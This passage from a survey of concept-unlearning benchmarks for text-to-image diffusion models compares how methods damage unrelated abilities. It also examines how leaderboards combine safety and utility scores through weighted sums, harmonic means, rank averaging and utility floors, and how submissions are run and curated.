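| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

Lower numbers are better in the first column and worse in the others. UCE preserves the neighbours best but removes the target least. But ESD is worse than MACE in every column, so weaker removal doesn't always mean less damage.

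UCE causes some loss of quality that its good scores don't reflect. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of concepts that UCE should have kept. The participants preferred the base model's image for overall quality in 74.2% of comparisons and UCE's in 10.4%. People notice errors such as a cheetah's legs being in the wrong place, but CLIP can still recognise the animal. The participants came from the researchers' own institution, and the study covered only UCE.

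Kim and colleagues tested concepts that often appear with the target, even if they don't resemble it. For nudity, the concept was "person". They prompted the unlearned model for a person and counted an image as a success if CLIP matched it better with "person" than with any of 80 labels for COCO objects. The CARE score is the share of images counted as successes.

| Method, nudity removed | CARE score for "person" | FID |
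|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.97 | 14.12 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 12.70 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 13.85 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 13.75 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 14.31 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 15.53 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 17.83 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which resist text attacks well in other tests, have the lowest scores here. They may resist those attacks partly because they are less able to generate people at all. STEREO's score exaggerates the loss, because people who checked its images found human figures, though badly degraded.

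Across all targets and methods, the CARE score agreed well with human judgements (a correlation of 0.905). The score may depend on CLIP more than Kim and colleagues believe. They repeated the test with SigLIP, a similar network, and concluded that the order of the methods stayed the same. But in their table AdvUnlearn has the highest SigLIP score, 0.80, ahead of the base model's 0.47. Unless the table contains an error, the choice of network changes the ranking of the method they criticise most. ReCARE is also their own method, and it trains on a list of concepts that occur together with the target.

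### Counting, colours and positions

Komaei Koma and colleagues looked for damage much further from the target. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two versions, and used two existing benchmarks to test the models on prompts like "a green banana and a brown dog". T2I-CompBench++ covers colour, shape, texture, number, spatial relations and other ways of combining things in a picture. GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present, with the right colour, number and position.

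Removal was measured on 200 I2P prompts for which the base model always produced nudity. To test for damage to the rest of the model, the same prompts were used after ChatGPT had rewritten them without the nudity, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". A model that answers questions about images then scored how well the new pictures matched the rewritten prompts.

| Method | Nudity removed | FID | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Harmless rewrites |
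|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 17.87 | 0.321 | 0.459 | 0.273 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 18.49 | 0.312 | – | 0.242 |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | 18.66 | 0.303 | – | 0.160 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.48 | 0.203 | 0.412 | 0.097 |
| SalUn | 100% | 22.97 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| ScissorHands | 100% | 49.49 | 0.118 | 0.016 | 0.053 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.11 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0.321 | 0.466 | 0.233 |
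| RECE | 97.5% | 17.78 | 0.304 | – | 0.240 |
| Receler | 95.0% | 18.18 | 0.299 | 0.439 | 0.262 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | 0.324 | 0.440 | 0.268 |
| EAP | 93.0% | 17.46 | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | 18.19 | 0.296 | – | 0.240 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 17.96 | 0.287 | 0.408 | 0.248 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.82 | 0.267 | 0.386 | 0.173 |
| RACE | 84.5% | 19.10 | 0.273 | – | 0.212 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 18.04 | 0.322 | 0.463 | 0.265 |
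| FMN | 32.0% | 17.71 | 0.310 | 0.434 | 0.255 |

Higher is better everywhere except for FID. The two benchmark columns are averages over their categories.

AdvUnlearn is the best example of damage that FID does not detect. Its FID is only 0.61 above the base model's, but its T2I-CompBench++ score is 36.6% lower, and its scores for colours and counting fall by about half. On the harmless rewrites, its score falls by 64.5%, which fits its low CARE score for "person". In prompts with several objects, it often leaves out the first one. SalUn and ScissorHands often generate repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, which contain no nudity.

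Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between strong erasure and the ability to combine things in a picture. The extreme cases support this. Six of the 17 models removed nudity for all 200 prompts, and four of those six have the worst T2I-CompBench++ scores in the table.

But ResAlign-u also removed nudity every time and lost only 2.8% on T2I-CompBench++. ACE failed on one prompt and matched the base model on average, although its score for positions in the picture fell by 31%. FMN left nudity in two thirds of the images and still did worse than ACE on both benchmarks. So the trade-off is common among current methods but not inevitable, at least without an attack. The study did not attack the models, and ACE or ResAlign-u might have done worse if it had.

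Unlearning damages some abilities more than others. Across all 17 models, T2I-CompBench++ scores fell by 41% for positions in the picture, 29% for colours, 23% for counting and 10% for shapes. SalUn, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, which have nearly stopped working, account for much of the decline. Without them, the drops are about 26% for positions, 15% for colours and 9% for counting.

AdvUnlearn's score falls less on GenEval than on T2I-CompBench++, with a total drop of 10.2%. It still draws single objects as well as the base model, but its success rate with two objects falls from 35.1% to 19.9%. The benchmarks' results differ most on colours and counting. On each of these, AdvUnlearn loses about half its score on T2I-CompBench++ but only about 8% on GenEval, so a developer who cares about colours or counting would have to look at the images.

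GenEval's position test is a poor measure of the damage from unlearning, because the base model already fails it. The base model's score of 0.033 would correspond to 13 correct images out of 400, and AdvUnlearn's 0.020 would correspond to 8. The study reports this as a drop of 38.5%.

### What should the model draw when the prompt asks for the forbidden concept?

Benchmarks differ on what a model should generate in place of a removed concept. An ASR counts any image without the concept as a success, even a brick wall or a grey square. Fuchi and Takagi argue that if a developer has removed Elon Musk, the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" should ideally produce a person who is not Musk.

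To measure this, they have GPT-4o describe the base model's image and the unlearned model's image for the same prompt, and then compare the two descriptions:

M₁ = λ · cos(t, t′)

Here t and t′ are the embeddings of the two descriptions, and λ is 0 if both GPT-4o and a second detector still find the concept, and 1 otherwise. This is one of four measures combined into a single score. For objects, almost all of the 11 methods tested preserved unrelated concepts, but many models did not follow the rest of a prompt that named the removed object. One weakness of M₁ is that the first description usually mentions the forbidden concept, so even an ideal replacement can't match it fully.

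HUB uses a vision-language model to check whether the things named in the prompt, other than the target, appear in the image. CA scores highest, with 60.1% of them present, compared with 56.4% for the base model. Moon and colleagues suspect that the base model does worse because it also has to fit the target into the picture. Receler removes concepts most thoroughly in HUB but scores lowest on this test, with 49.7%.

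HUB leaves NSFW content out of this test and gives those images only an aesthetic score, which rates how attractive an image is. An image can therefore score well even if it doesn't match the prompt. SLD's images for NSFW prompts score 5.32, above the base model's 5.10, and MACE's score 4.86.

Amara and colleagues also measured how well images fit prompts that name the erased concept. The score fell from 84.1 for the base model to 57.6 for UCE and 38.2 for MACE. They treat this drop as expected, since the concept should be missing. Under HUB's approach, part of the drop could count as damage if the background and other objects had also disappeared.

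The right output for a prompt like "a nude man on a beach" depends on the product. One company may want a man in swimming trunks, while another would rather return a blank image and an explanation. The UnlearnDiffAtk board counts both as successful unlearning.

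## What happens when safety and utility are combined into one ranking?

The *UnlearnDiffAtk* leaderboard measures both safety and utility but orders its rows by post-attack ASR alone. The table shows the leaderboard's nudity results from January 2026, with the lowest ASR first.

| Method | Pre-attack ASR | Post-attack ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0% | 2.11% | 233 | 0.180 |
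| ScissorHands | 0% | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| SalUn | 1.41% | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75% | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| MACE | 9.1% | 74.57% | 16.9 | 0.239 |
| RECE | 13.38% | 75.42% | 17.2 | 0.259 |
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 21.83% | 79.58% | 17.1 | 0.309 |
| SAFREE | 26.06% | 85.59% | 19.28 | 0.259 |
| SPM | 54.93% | 91.55% | 17.48 | 0.310 |
| FMN | 88.03% | 97.89% | 16.86 | 0.308 |

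EraseDiff ranks first because the attack brought nudity back for only 3 of 142 prompts, but it also has the worst FID and CLIP score. The attack succeeds on 30 prompts against AdvUnlearn, which has an FID of 19.34. A model that produced only noise would rank above them all, so Eval-Learn's *Concepts* recommends reading erasure and retention scores together.

### Comparison without weights

Some pairs of methods can be ranked without deciding how much utility matters. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier.

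Six of the eleven methods are on the Pareto frontier for post-attack ASR and FID: FMN, MACE, AdvUnlearn, SalUn, ScissorHands and EraseDiff. MACE dominates the five methods that are not on it. However, its ASR is less than two points below those of RECE and ESD, a difference well within sampling error.

The frontier gives no ranking of the methods on it. Moving from AdvUnlearn to SalUn lowers the ASR by about 10 points and raises FID by about 14, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for. Adding the CLIP score as a third measure makes the comparison even less decisive, because ten of the eleven methods are then on the frontier, with only SAFREE excluded.

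The conflict is much milder on the board's other five tasks, Van Gogh and the four objects. AdvUnlearn has the lowest post-attack ASR on all five (tied with ScissorHands for the church), and its FID is within 1.8 points of the best on each, so most ways of combining the two measures would put it first. EraseDiff's FID is 233 for nudity but only 17.46 for the church. The choice of ranking rule therefore matters most for nudity, the only harmful concept on the board.

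### A weighted sum

The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* combines safety (S) and quality (Q) in its BenchScore. It publishes the score at a safety weight of 0.6 and again at 0.4, but not S and Q themselves. Two equations are enough to recover them:

S = 3 · BenchScore(0.6) − 2 · BenchScore(0.4)

Q = 3 · BenchScore(0.4) − 2 · BenchScore(0.6)

Anyone who knows S and Q can calculate the ranking for any weight. The table shows the six methods on the Pareto frontier for S and Q in July 2026.

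| Method | S | Q | Average BenchScore | Safety weight at which it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraSCE | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.488 | Above 0.94 |
| SSD | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.808 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| SLD | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.772 | Never |
| MACE | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.804 | 0.29 to 0.48 |
| UCE | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.759 | Never |
| SAFREE | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.719 | Below 0.29 |

SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which weakens the model parameters that matter most for the concept, ranks first on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's overall safety weight is 0.5, and MACE would rank first at any weight below 0.48. The leaderboard's two scores have different winners, with SSD first at a safety weight of 0.6 and MACE first at 0.4.

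SLD and UCE can't rank first at any weight, although no other method dominates them. A weighted sum always ranks a method on the outer edge of the frontier first, and these two lie slightly inside the lines that connect their neighbours. A developer who sets firm minimums for both S and Q might still find that SLD or UCE fits best.

A weighted sum also lets a very good result make up for a very bad one. At a safety weight of 0.6, TraSCE scores 0.576 and CoGFD, a fine-tuning method, scores 0.571. Yet TraSCE scores 0 on TIFA, which tests whether images show what the prompt asked for.

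### How BenchScore scales its measures

FID and ASR have different units, so they need a common scale before anyone can add them. Neither the leaderboard nor Mansi and colleagues explain how S and Q do this, but the published figures are enough to work it out. Each measure is rescaled so that the worst method on the board gets 0 and the best gets 1:

scaled value = (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

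S is the unweighted average of the three ASRs and UA (unlearning accuracy), all scaled. Q is the average of scaled FID, CLIP score, TIFA and IRA (the share of images of retained concepts that a classifier recognises). The leaderboard shows only the mean of UA and IRA, but the two values can be separated. Calculating S and Q this way reproduces the BenchScores of all twelve methods to within 0.0001.

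This kind of scaling magnifies small differences. The Ring-A-Bell ASRs range only from 0 to 0.2, apparently from zero to two failures in ten images. One more failed image therefore lowers a method's scaled score on that measure by half the scale and its average BenchScore by 0.0625. SSD leads MACE by 0.0037, about one-seventeenth of that drop.

Adding a new method can also change the order of the existing ones. Suppose the new method has an ASR of 0.24 on I2P, worse than any method now listed, and its other results fall within the current ranges. The worst I2P value would move from 0.20 to 0.24, which would raise the score MACE gets for its ASR of 0.04. SSD's score would stay the same because its ASR is 0. MACE would then take first place, even though neither model had changed.

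The board also seems to score UA in the wrong direction. Eval-Learn defines UA as UnlearnCanvas does, so a higher value means better unlearning. But the published BenchScores fit only if a higher UA lowers S. The UA values agree with the documentation, since the three methods with the highest ASR on I2P (CA, SAFREE and CoGFD) have a UA of 0.1 or 0. If a higher UA raised S instead, SLD would lead with 0.825, followed by MACE with 0.822, and SSD would fall to third with 0.754.

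The maintainers could avoid the problem with new entrants by choosing fixed end points, such as 0 and the base model's result for each ASR. FID would still need an arbitrary upper limit.

### Harmonic means

Thakral and colleagues chose a single score for Genμ to make the assessment fair and comprehensive. This score, ERR, is the harmonic mean of five accuracies, three for forgetting and two for retention. The invented results below show how ERR differs from a plain mean.

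| Model | Three forgetting accuracies | Two retention accuracies | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws only noise | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Has unlearned nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fails under attack | 1, 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Fairly good at everything | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The harmonic mean for the third row is 5 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 0.36. This puts the model far below the one in the last row, although a plain mean ranks it higher. The harmonic mean also gives zero to both trivial solutions, which suits a benchmark with two opposing demands.

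A small improvement in an accuracy A raises the score in proportion to 1/A², so the score is most sensitive to the lowest accuracy. In the third row, raising 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the score from 0.36 to 0.56, while lowering one of the perfect accuracies to 0.9 reduces it by less than 0.004. A team can therefore see which accuracy to work on, but sampling error in the lowest accuracy also has the largest effect on the score.

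A score that combines erasure and preservation can mislead even the people who calculate it. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) removes a dog breed, the Welsh Springer Spaniel, and reports the harmonic mean of its accuracy at erasing the breed and its accuracy at preserving similar concepts. The full method scores 95.97. Without the part of the training that protects similar concepts, the score falls to 38.58. The paper cites this drop as evidence of how well that part preserves them, but the combined score alone doesn't show which accuracy fell.

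Most of the drop in the combined score came from erasure accuracy, which fell from 99.60% to 25.40%, while preservation accuracy fell only from 92.60% to 80.24%. If erasure had stayed at 99.60%, the combined score would still have been about 89.

Benchmarks can also use the same name for different formulas. Genμ's ERR has five parts, but Eval-Learn describes its own ERR as the harmonic mean of forgetting, retention and adversarial robustness, without the separate accuracy for close neighbours that Genμ includes.

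Harmonic means work best when every measure is already an accuracy between 0 and 1. *FADE* (2025), which tests unlearning on Stable Diffusion and Flux, also includes FID and CLIP score, so it first scales both to between 0 and 1 relative to a baseline. The combined score then depends on the scaling.

The nudity results on the UnlearnDiffAtk board make a good test case. Let E be 1 minus the post-attack ASR, and take the harmonic mean of E and a utility score F based on FID. Here are two plausible ways to calculate F:

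| Utility score F | AdvUnlearn | SalUn | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FID on the board ÷ the method's FID | 0.83 | 0.64 | AdvUnlearn |
| Linear scale from the worst FID (0) to the best (1) | 0.88 | 0.90 | SalUn |

EraseDiff's FID of 233 stretches the linear scale so much that SalUn's 33.62 looks almost as good as AdvUnlearn's 19.34. EraseDiff's output is too degraded for it to rank first under either version, but including it determines whether AdvUnlearn or SalUn does.

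Kim and colleagues use yet another composite, RATIO, based on the area of a triangle. Its three values, each scaled to between 0 and 1, are robustness D, utility U and the CARE score C. The formula simplifies to

RATIO = (D·U + U·C + C·D) ÷ 3

RATIO penalizes one very low value less than a harmonic mean does. A model with no robustness but perfect results on the other two values scores 0.33, whereas a harmonic mean would give it zero.

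### HUB's average rank

Ranking the methods on each measure avoids the scaling problem because only their order counts. When Moon and colleagues average the ranks on HUB's nine measures, UCE comes first with 2.8, ahead of Receler with 3.3. The table shows some of the results behind these ranks. All columns except the two for NSFW are averages over HUB's four categories.

| Method | Images with the concept | NSFW: unsafe images | NSFW: unsafe images under attack | FID | Unlearning time, minutes |
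|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.9% | 64.7% | 79.6% | 13.2 | – |
| UCE | 25.0% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% | 15.2 | 100 |
| SLD | 22.8% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 16.6 | 0 |
| CA | 30.1% | 43.8% | 58.8% | 14.2 | 37 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 14.5 | 106 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 34.4% | 36.0% | 15.3 | 140 |
| SA | 17.3% | 32.7% | 44.7% | 32.6 | 29,980 |

UCE ranks first for harmful content in the combined ranking, but compared with the base model it reduces unsafe images by only 4.4 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 1.6 points under attack.

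UCE ranks first overall mainly because of the choice of measures. Of the nine, three concern safety (how often the concept appears with ordinary prompts, with translated prompts and under attack), five concern utility and one concerns efficiency. UCE ranks sixth, fifth and sixth on the safety measures, but first on four of the utility measures and second on the other. The next table shows the overall ranking when the same ranks are weighted differently.

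| Method | Average safety rank | Average utility rank | Efficiency rank | HUB's mean rank | Safety and utility weighted equally | Mean rank, NSFW only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 5.7 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Receler | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| SLD | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| CA | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| ESD | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| MACE | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
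| SA | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Receler ranks first if safety and utility each count for half and efficiency is left out. If efficiency is left out without that equal weighting, UCE still leads by 2.9 to 3.3.

SLD ranks first for NSFW content only because efficiency is included. Without the efficiency rank, Receler would lead with 2.6 to SLD's 2.9. SLD's time is zero because it needs no training, although it adds computation to every image it generates. It is hard to see why a one-off difference of 100 minutes should count as much as resistance to attacks.

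Averaging over the categories hides how unevenly UCE removes concepts, with the best result on celebrities and the worst on NSFW content. A poor result in one category can also lower a method's overall rank. MACE ranks last on how well images match ordinary captions, but only because it scores very low after NSFW unlearning. Its average over the other three categories would put it fifth.

Ranks also don't reflect the size of a difference. SLD is one place ahead of MACE on keeping the rest of a prompt intact, with 56.9% against 56.6%. SA is one place behind SLD on FID, with 32.6 against 16.6. Each gap counts as one rank, although the first is trivial and the second is serious.

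### Why a new method can reorder the others

With HUB's seven methods, SLD and CA tie at 3.7. Without ESD, SLD would be ahead. ESD beats SLD on four measures and CA on only three, so including it moves SLD down one more place in total than CA.

First place could change in the same way. Suppose two new methods, perhaps two versions of one mediocre method, ranked between Receler and UCE on all three safety measures and below both on the other six. UCE's mean rank would worsen from 2.8 to 3.4 while Receler's stayed at 3.3, moving Receler ahead of UCE.

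In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found that adding a model to a language-model benchmark often reverses the order of models already in the combined ranking. They ranked models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. On world history questions, adding a 16th model, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

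Their paper builds on a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. In a benchmark, the measures act as voters and the methods as candidates. With at least three methods and two measures, no rule for combining rankings can meet all these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- The result is a consistent order, without cycles.
- If every measure prefers one method to another, so does the result.
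- The order of two methods depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Average rank breaks the third condition. Majority voting, where one method beats another if it is better on more measures, meets that condition but can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found sets of three measures that produced cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also show that cycles disappear when the rankings have enough structure in common, for example when all methods can be placed along one line so that, on each measure, methods do worse the further they are from that measure's best point.

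HUB's overall ranks happen to contain no majority cycle, but majority voting wouldn't solve its problem. UCE would still rank first, and CA would rank second despite coming last on all three safety measures, because five of the nine votes come from utility measures.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A weighted sum of scores on a fixed scale can meet all four conditions in their usual sense, as long as no single measure has all the weight. But someone still has to choose the scale and weights.

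### The case for one number

Many readers of a leaderboard want to know which method to try first, and they can't read that off a table with nine columns. A competition like Genμ also needs a winner. A single score gives researchers a clear target, and publishing the formula in advance makes it harder for them to advertise only the measure on which their method does best.

These are good reasons to publish a composite score, but the separate scores can be published alongside it. HUB and the UnlearnDiffAtk board list scores in separate columns, so readers can check which method would rank first under another rule.

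### A minimum level of utility

Another option is to require a minimum level of utility and then rank the methods that pass by ASR. A method with a very low ASR then can't rank first if its images are unusable.

A 2025 competition for language models shows why a minimum utility score can be necessary. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked teams to make models forget particular documents. The final score was the plain mean of three parts: how well the model had forgotten and retained the right documents, how hard it was to tell which texts it had been trained on, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the larger of two models, entries also had to keep at least 75% of the original MMLU accuracy, which meant scoring at least 0.371.

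| Team | Forgetting and retaining | Hiding training texts | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711, disqualified |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706, first place |

Without the floor, SHA256 would have won with a model that did little better than guessing among four answers. The organisers set no floor for the smaller model because it scored close to chance even before unlearning, and SHA256 came second with that model.

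Teams can aim for a minimum utility score just as they can aim for a high ranking. Most entries scored above the minimum of 0.371, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before they fell below it. A minimum is partly meant to have this effect, but it also means that a method may have only just enough utility to pass. Passing also doesn't guarantee that a model works properly, as the winning model reportedly produced garbage for certain prompts.

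On the UnlearnDiffAtk board, the winner for nudity would depend on where the utility floor is set. Lower FID is better, so the floor is a maximum FID. MACE leads with a maximum of 19, AdvUnlearn with 20, SalUn with 35 and ScissorHands with 130. Small differences in FID between studies are common, so a maximum of 19 or 20 could exclude or admit AdvUnlearn by chance.

The choice of utility measure matters even more. Suppose a method had to keep 75% of the base model's score on T2I-CompBench++, the test of colours, counting and positions that Komaei Koma and colleagues used. In their results, AdvUnlearn keeps 63%, SalUn 52%, ScissorHands 37% and EraseDiff 16%. These four are the only methods on the UnlearnDiffAtk board with a post-attack ASR below 70% for nudity, and all of them would fail the requirement. MACE would then rank first, with an ASR of 74.57%.

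This is only a rough check, because it combines two studies that may have run the methods differently. But it suggests that AdvUnlearn would meet a floor based on FID despite damage that many users would notice.

### Publishing the frontier

Maintainers could also publish the whole safety-utility frontier and let readers choose the balance they want. Ideally, each method would appear as a curve, because most methods have a setting that trades utility for stronger unlearning.

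*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) plots such curves for its method, CePU, on models that need only a few steps per image. The setting λ controls how strongly training protects harmless prompts, so raising it improves utility but weakens unlearning. A λ of 100 gives a good balance for removing two actors, but the best value for nudity is 10. A leaderboard that tested CePU with the same λ on every task would understate its performance on at least one of these.

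UCE may be a case where single points have misled readers. On HUB, it preserves the rest of the model best but removes concepts less thoroughly than most methods. On Zhang and colleagues' UnlearnCanvas board, it removes 98.40% of styles but keeps only 60.22% of the other styles, while SalUn removes 86.26% and keeps 90.39%. The benchmarks use different models and concepts, which could explain the discrepancy, but they may also have run UCE at different strengths. A curve from each benchmark could distinguish these explanations.

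The drawback of testing several settings is the computing time. Testing one method for nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 62 GPU-hours, so testing it at five settings would take about 310. Maintainers could reduce this by drawing the curve with the pre-attack ASR and attacking only one or two settings, but the setting that looks best without an attack may not be best with one.

A frontier can also mislead when its measures leave out something important. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) scores debiasing methods for image models on the variety of people shown and on CLIP score. DeCoDi dominates nearly all the other methods, but neither measure captures how good the images look. The paper warns that relying on such a frontier alone can lead people to choose models that are unusable in practice.

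## Who may submit, who runs the test, and what can go wrong?

All of these ranking rules take the scores as given. But a score also depends on who ran the test, which settings they used and whether anyone can correct a mistake later. Four of the projects accept entries from outside teams:

| Benchmark | What a team hands in | Who runs the test | Can a steering method enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A model, after an email or a GitHub issue | The maintainers | Yes; the board lists SAFREE |
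| UnlearnCanvas | A checkpoint (the model's saved weights) | The maintainers | Not as a checkpoint |
| eval-unlearn | Code | The maintainers, after a review | Yes; five of the twelve methods steer |
| Genμ | A results file, then the models | The entrants, then the organisers | The rules assume changed weights |

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described automatic testing as a future feature of UnlearnCanvas. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) provides human-labelled prompts and images for testing moderation filters and comparing attacks designed to get past them.

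### Maintainers who also compete

The UnlearnDiffAtk maintainers run the same attack on every model they receive, so a team can't substitute a weaker attack or leave out a bad result. But the maintainers also chose the settings for the older methods, and AdvUnlearn, a method on the leaderboard, comes largely from the same researchers as the attack.

The public file history shows that the maintainers add scores to the board by directly editing small text files, one per task. On 17 June 2024, the account DamonDemon changed the nudity file. It changed three others the same day, in *Update assets/vangogh.csv*, *Update assets/tench.csv* and *Update assets/garbage.csv*. None of the four edits has a description, and another account accepted each within the day. According to the profile *Yimeng Zhang* on Hugging Face, DamonDemon belongs to the Michigan State group and co-wrote the AdvUnlearn paper.

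Each edit removed six lines and added seven to nine. In all four files, the number of lines added equals one header plus one row for each method now in the table, excluding three methods that were included later. The edits probably replaced whole tables, which would mean that a developer of AdvUnlearn entered the scores for both AdvUnlearn and its rivals.

This is not evidence of cheating. The board was new and needed entries. Miksa and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, found an even lower ASR for AdvUnlearn, though Li and colleagues found a much higher one. Still, researchers know their own method best and may unintentionally set up a rival's less well.

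The three later methods, MACE, RECE and SAFREE, seem to have been added in about January 2025, when an account called kylemin made an edit labelled "More methods added" to the files that Intel hosts. Their attack scores fit 118 and 41 prompts instead of 142 and 50. Their CLIP scores on the *UnlearnDiffAtk* board also differ from those of the older entries. For Van Gogh, the three newer methods score between 0.233 and 0.265, while the six older ones score between 0.304 and 0.311.

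The maintainers probably measured the second batch with a different set-up, such as another version of CLIP. If so, readers can't compare CLIP scores between the two batches. For nudity, MACE's CLIP score of 0.239 is close to ScissorHands' 0.235, although MACE has an FID of 16.9 and ScissorHands has one of 128.53. MACE and SAFREE also have lower CLIP scores than AdvUnlearn here, but higher ones on the eval-unlearn board.

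The board is also out of date. In January 2026 its tables for the tench, parachute and garbage truck had no method added after 2024, and STEREO was missing from every table. The rows have no test dates. OPTML-Group also has a second copy, *UnlearnDiffAtk-Unlearned-DM-Benchmark*, whose files had not changed for about six months by the turn of 2025.

### Code review does not check the settings

To enter the eval-unlearn board, a team writes a wrapper, a small program that connects its method to the library, and submits it as a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code). The maintainers review and merge the wrapper, then run the test themselves. Outsiders can see how a method was connected more easily from a pull request than from a private email.

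The wrapper takes prompts and a seed and returns images, so it works for both steering methods and methods that change the model's weights. White-box attacks also need the model's gradients, which the wrapper doesn't return.

eval-learn's *Contributing* sets out eleven checks for a new method. They test, for instance, whether it returns one image per prompt, passes on the seed and raises an error if the concept's name is missing. None of them tests whether the method removes the concept or reproduces its published results. At least one check replaces the method's own software with a stand-in, so code can pass it without the real method running at all.

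A wrongly configured method can therefore reach the leaderboard. ESD may be an example, since its FID is much worse here than on the UnlearnDiffAtk board. The sample configuration on the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* trains ESD's layers outside cross-attention, as Gandikota and colleagues recommended for nudity, so if the maintainers used it, the choice of layers doesn't explain the worse FID. Requiring a comparison with the method's original results would have revealed the difference before publication.

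The library's default MMA-Diffusion attack uses far less compute than the original, although Mansi and colleagues state that the default settings follow the original papers or accepted conventions. A contributor therefore can't assume that a default matches the original paper. The board could also mix scores from different versions of the library. In July 2026 it listed its methods under version 0.1.6, and by September the library had reached version 1.1.2, so this will happen if the maintainers test a new method with the current version and don't rerun the other twelve.

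But this board doesn't have UnlearnDiffAtk's conflict of interest, because no one on the Imperial College team that runs it is an author of any of the twelve methods.

### What happened in the Genμ competition

At first, Genμ entrants reported their own results. From 1 June 2025, they could run an evaluation script on Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser, and upload the resulting file to the competition site Kaggle. Kaggle graded the file automatically and updated a public ranking.

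A shared script makes everyone use the same prompts and calculations, but it doesn't prove which model produced the results. An entrant could edit the file, or run several versions and upload the best. Vatsa also announced on 22 June, almost six weeks before the deadline, that the prompt files were already public.

The online stage also tested only forgetting, with direct, indirect and adversarial prompts, so a model that generated only noise could have done well. Such a model would fail the tests of unrelated and neighbouring concepts, which the organisers left for a later review.

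The organisers then stopped using the Kaggle ranking. In a notice on the Genμ Challenge site, they wrote that because of "some glitches on Kaggle" they would consider only the final models, which entrants were to send by email or through a form. They didn't explain what had gone wrong. The change removed the weakest part of the procedure, since the organisers would now test every model themselves, but it also left outsiders without a public ranking to follow.

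For the final upload, a team could submit 20 models, each with one concept removed, or a single model with several concepts removed, either together or one after another. These are very different tasks, because each additional removal is another chance for a model to lose something else. The rules describe one score for all three options and no adjustment for difficulty.

The organisers planned an offline review from 7 August, with the harmonic mean of five accuracies as the main score. The U&Me Workshop page called the main score the Forgetting-Retention Score and described robustness as an additional test. An entrant who read only that page could have aimed for a different balance of forgetting, retention and robustness.

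If two entries tied, the organisers would prefer the one with the smaller value of

(1/N) Σ ‖θ_orig − θ_un‖ ÷ P

Here N is the number of concepts, θ_orig and θ_un are the weights before and after unlearning, and P is the total number of parameters. Every entry starts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so P is the same for all and doesn't affect the order.

Distance between weights is a poor measure of damage, though the reason for using it is that a smaller change should do less. An attention layer multiplies the outputs of two matrices, called the query and key matrices. If a team doubled every number in one and halved every number in the other, the model would generate the same images apart from rounding errors, yet the formula would give a large distance. A small change in an important layer can also ruin many images.

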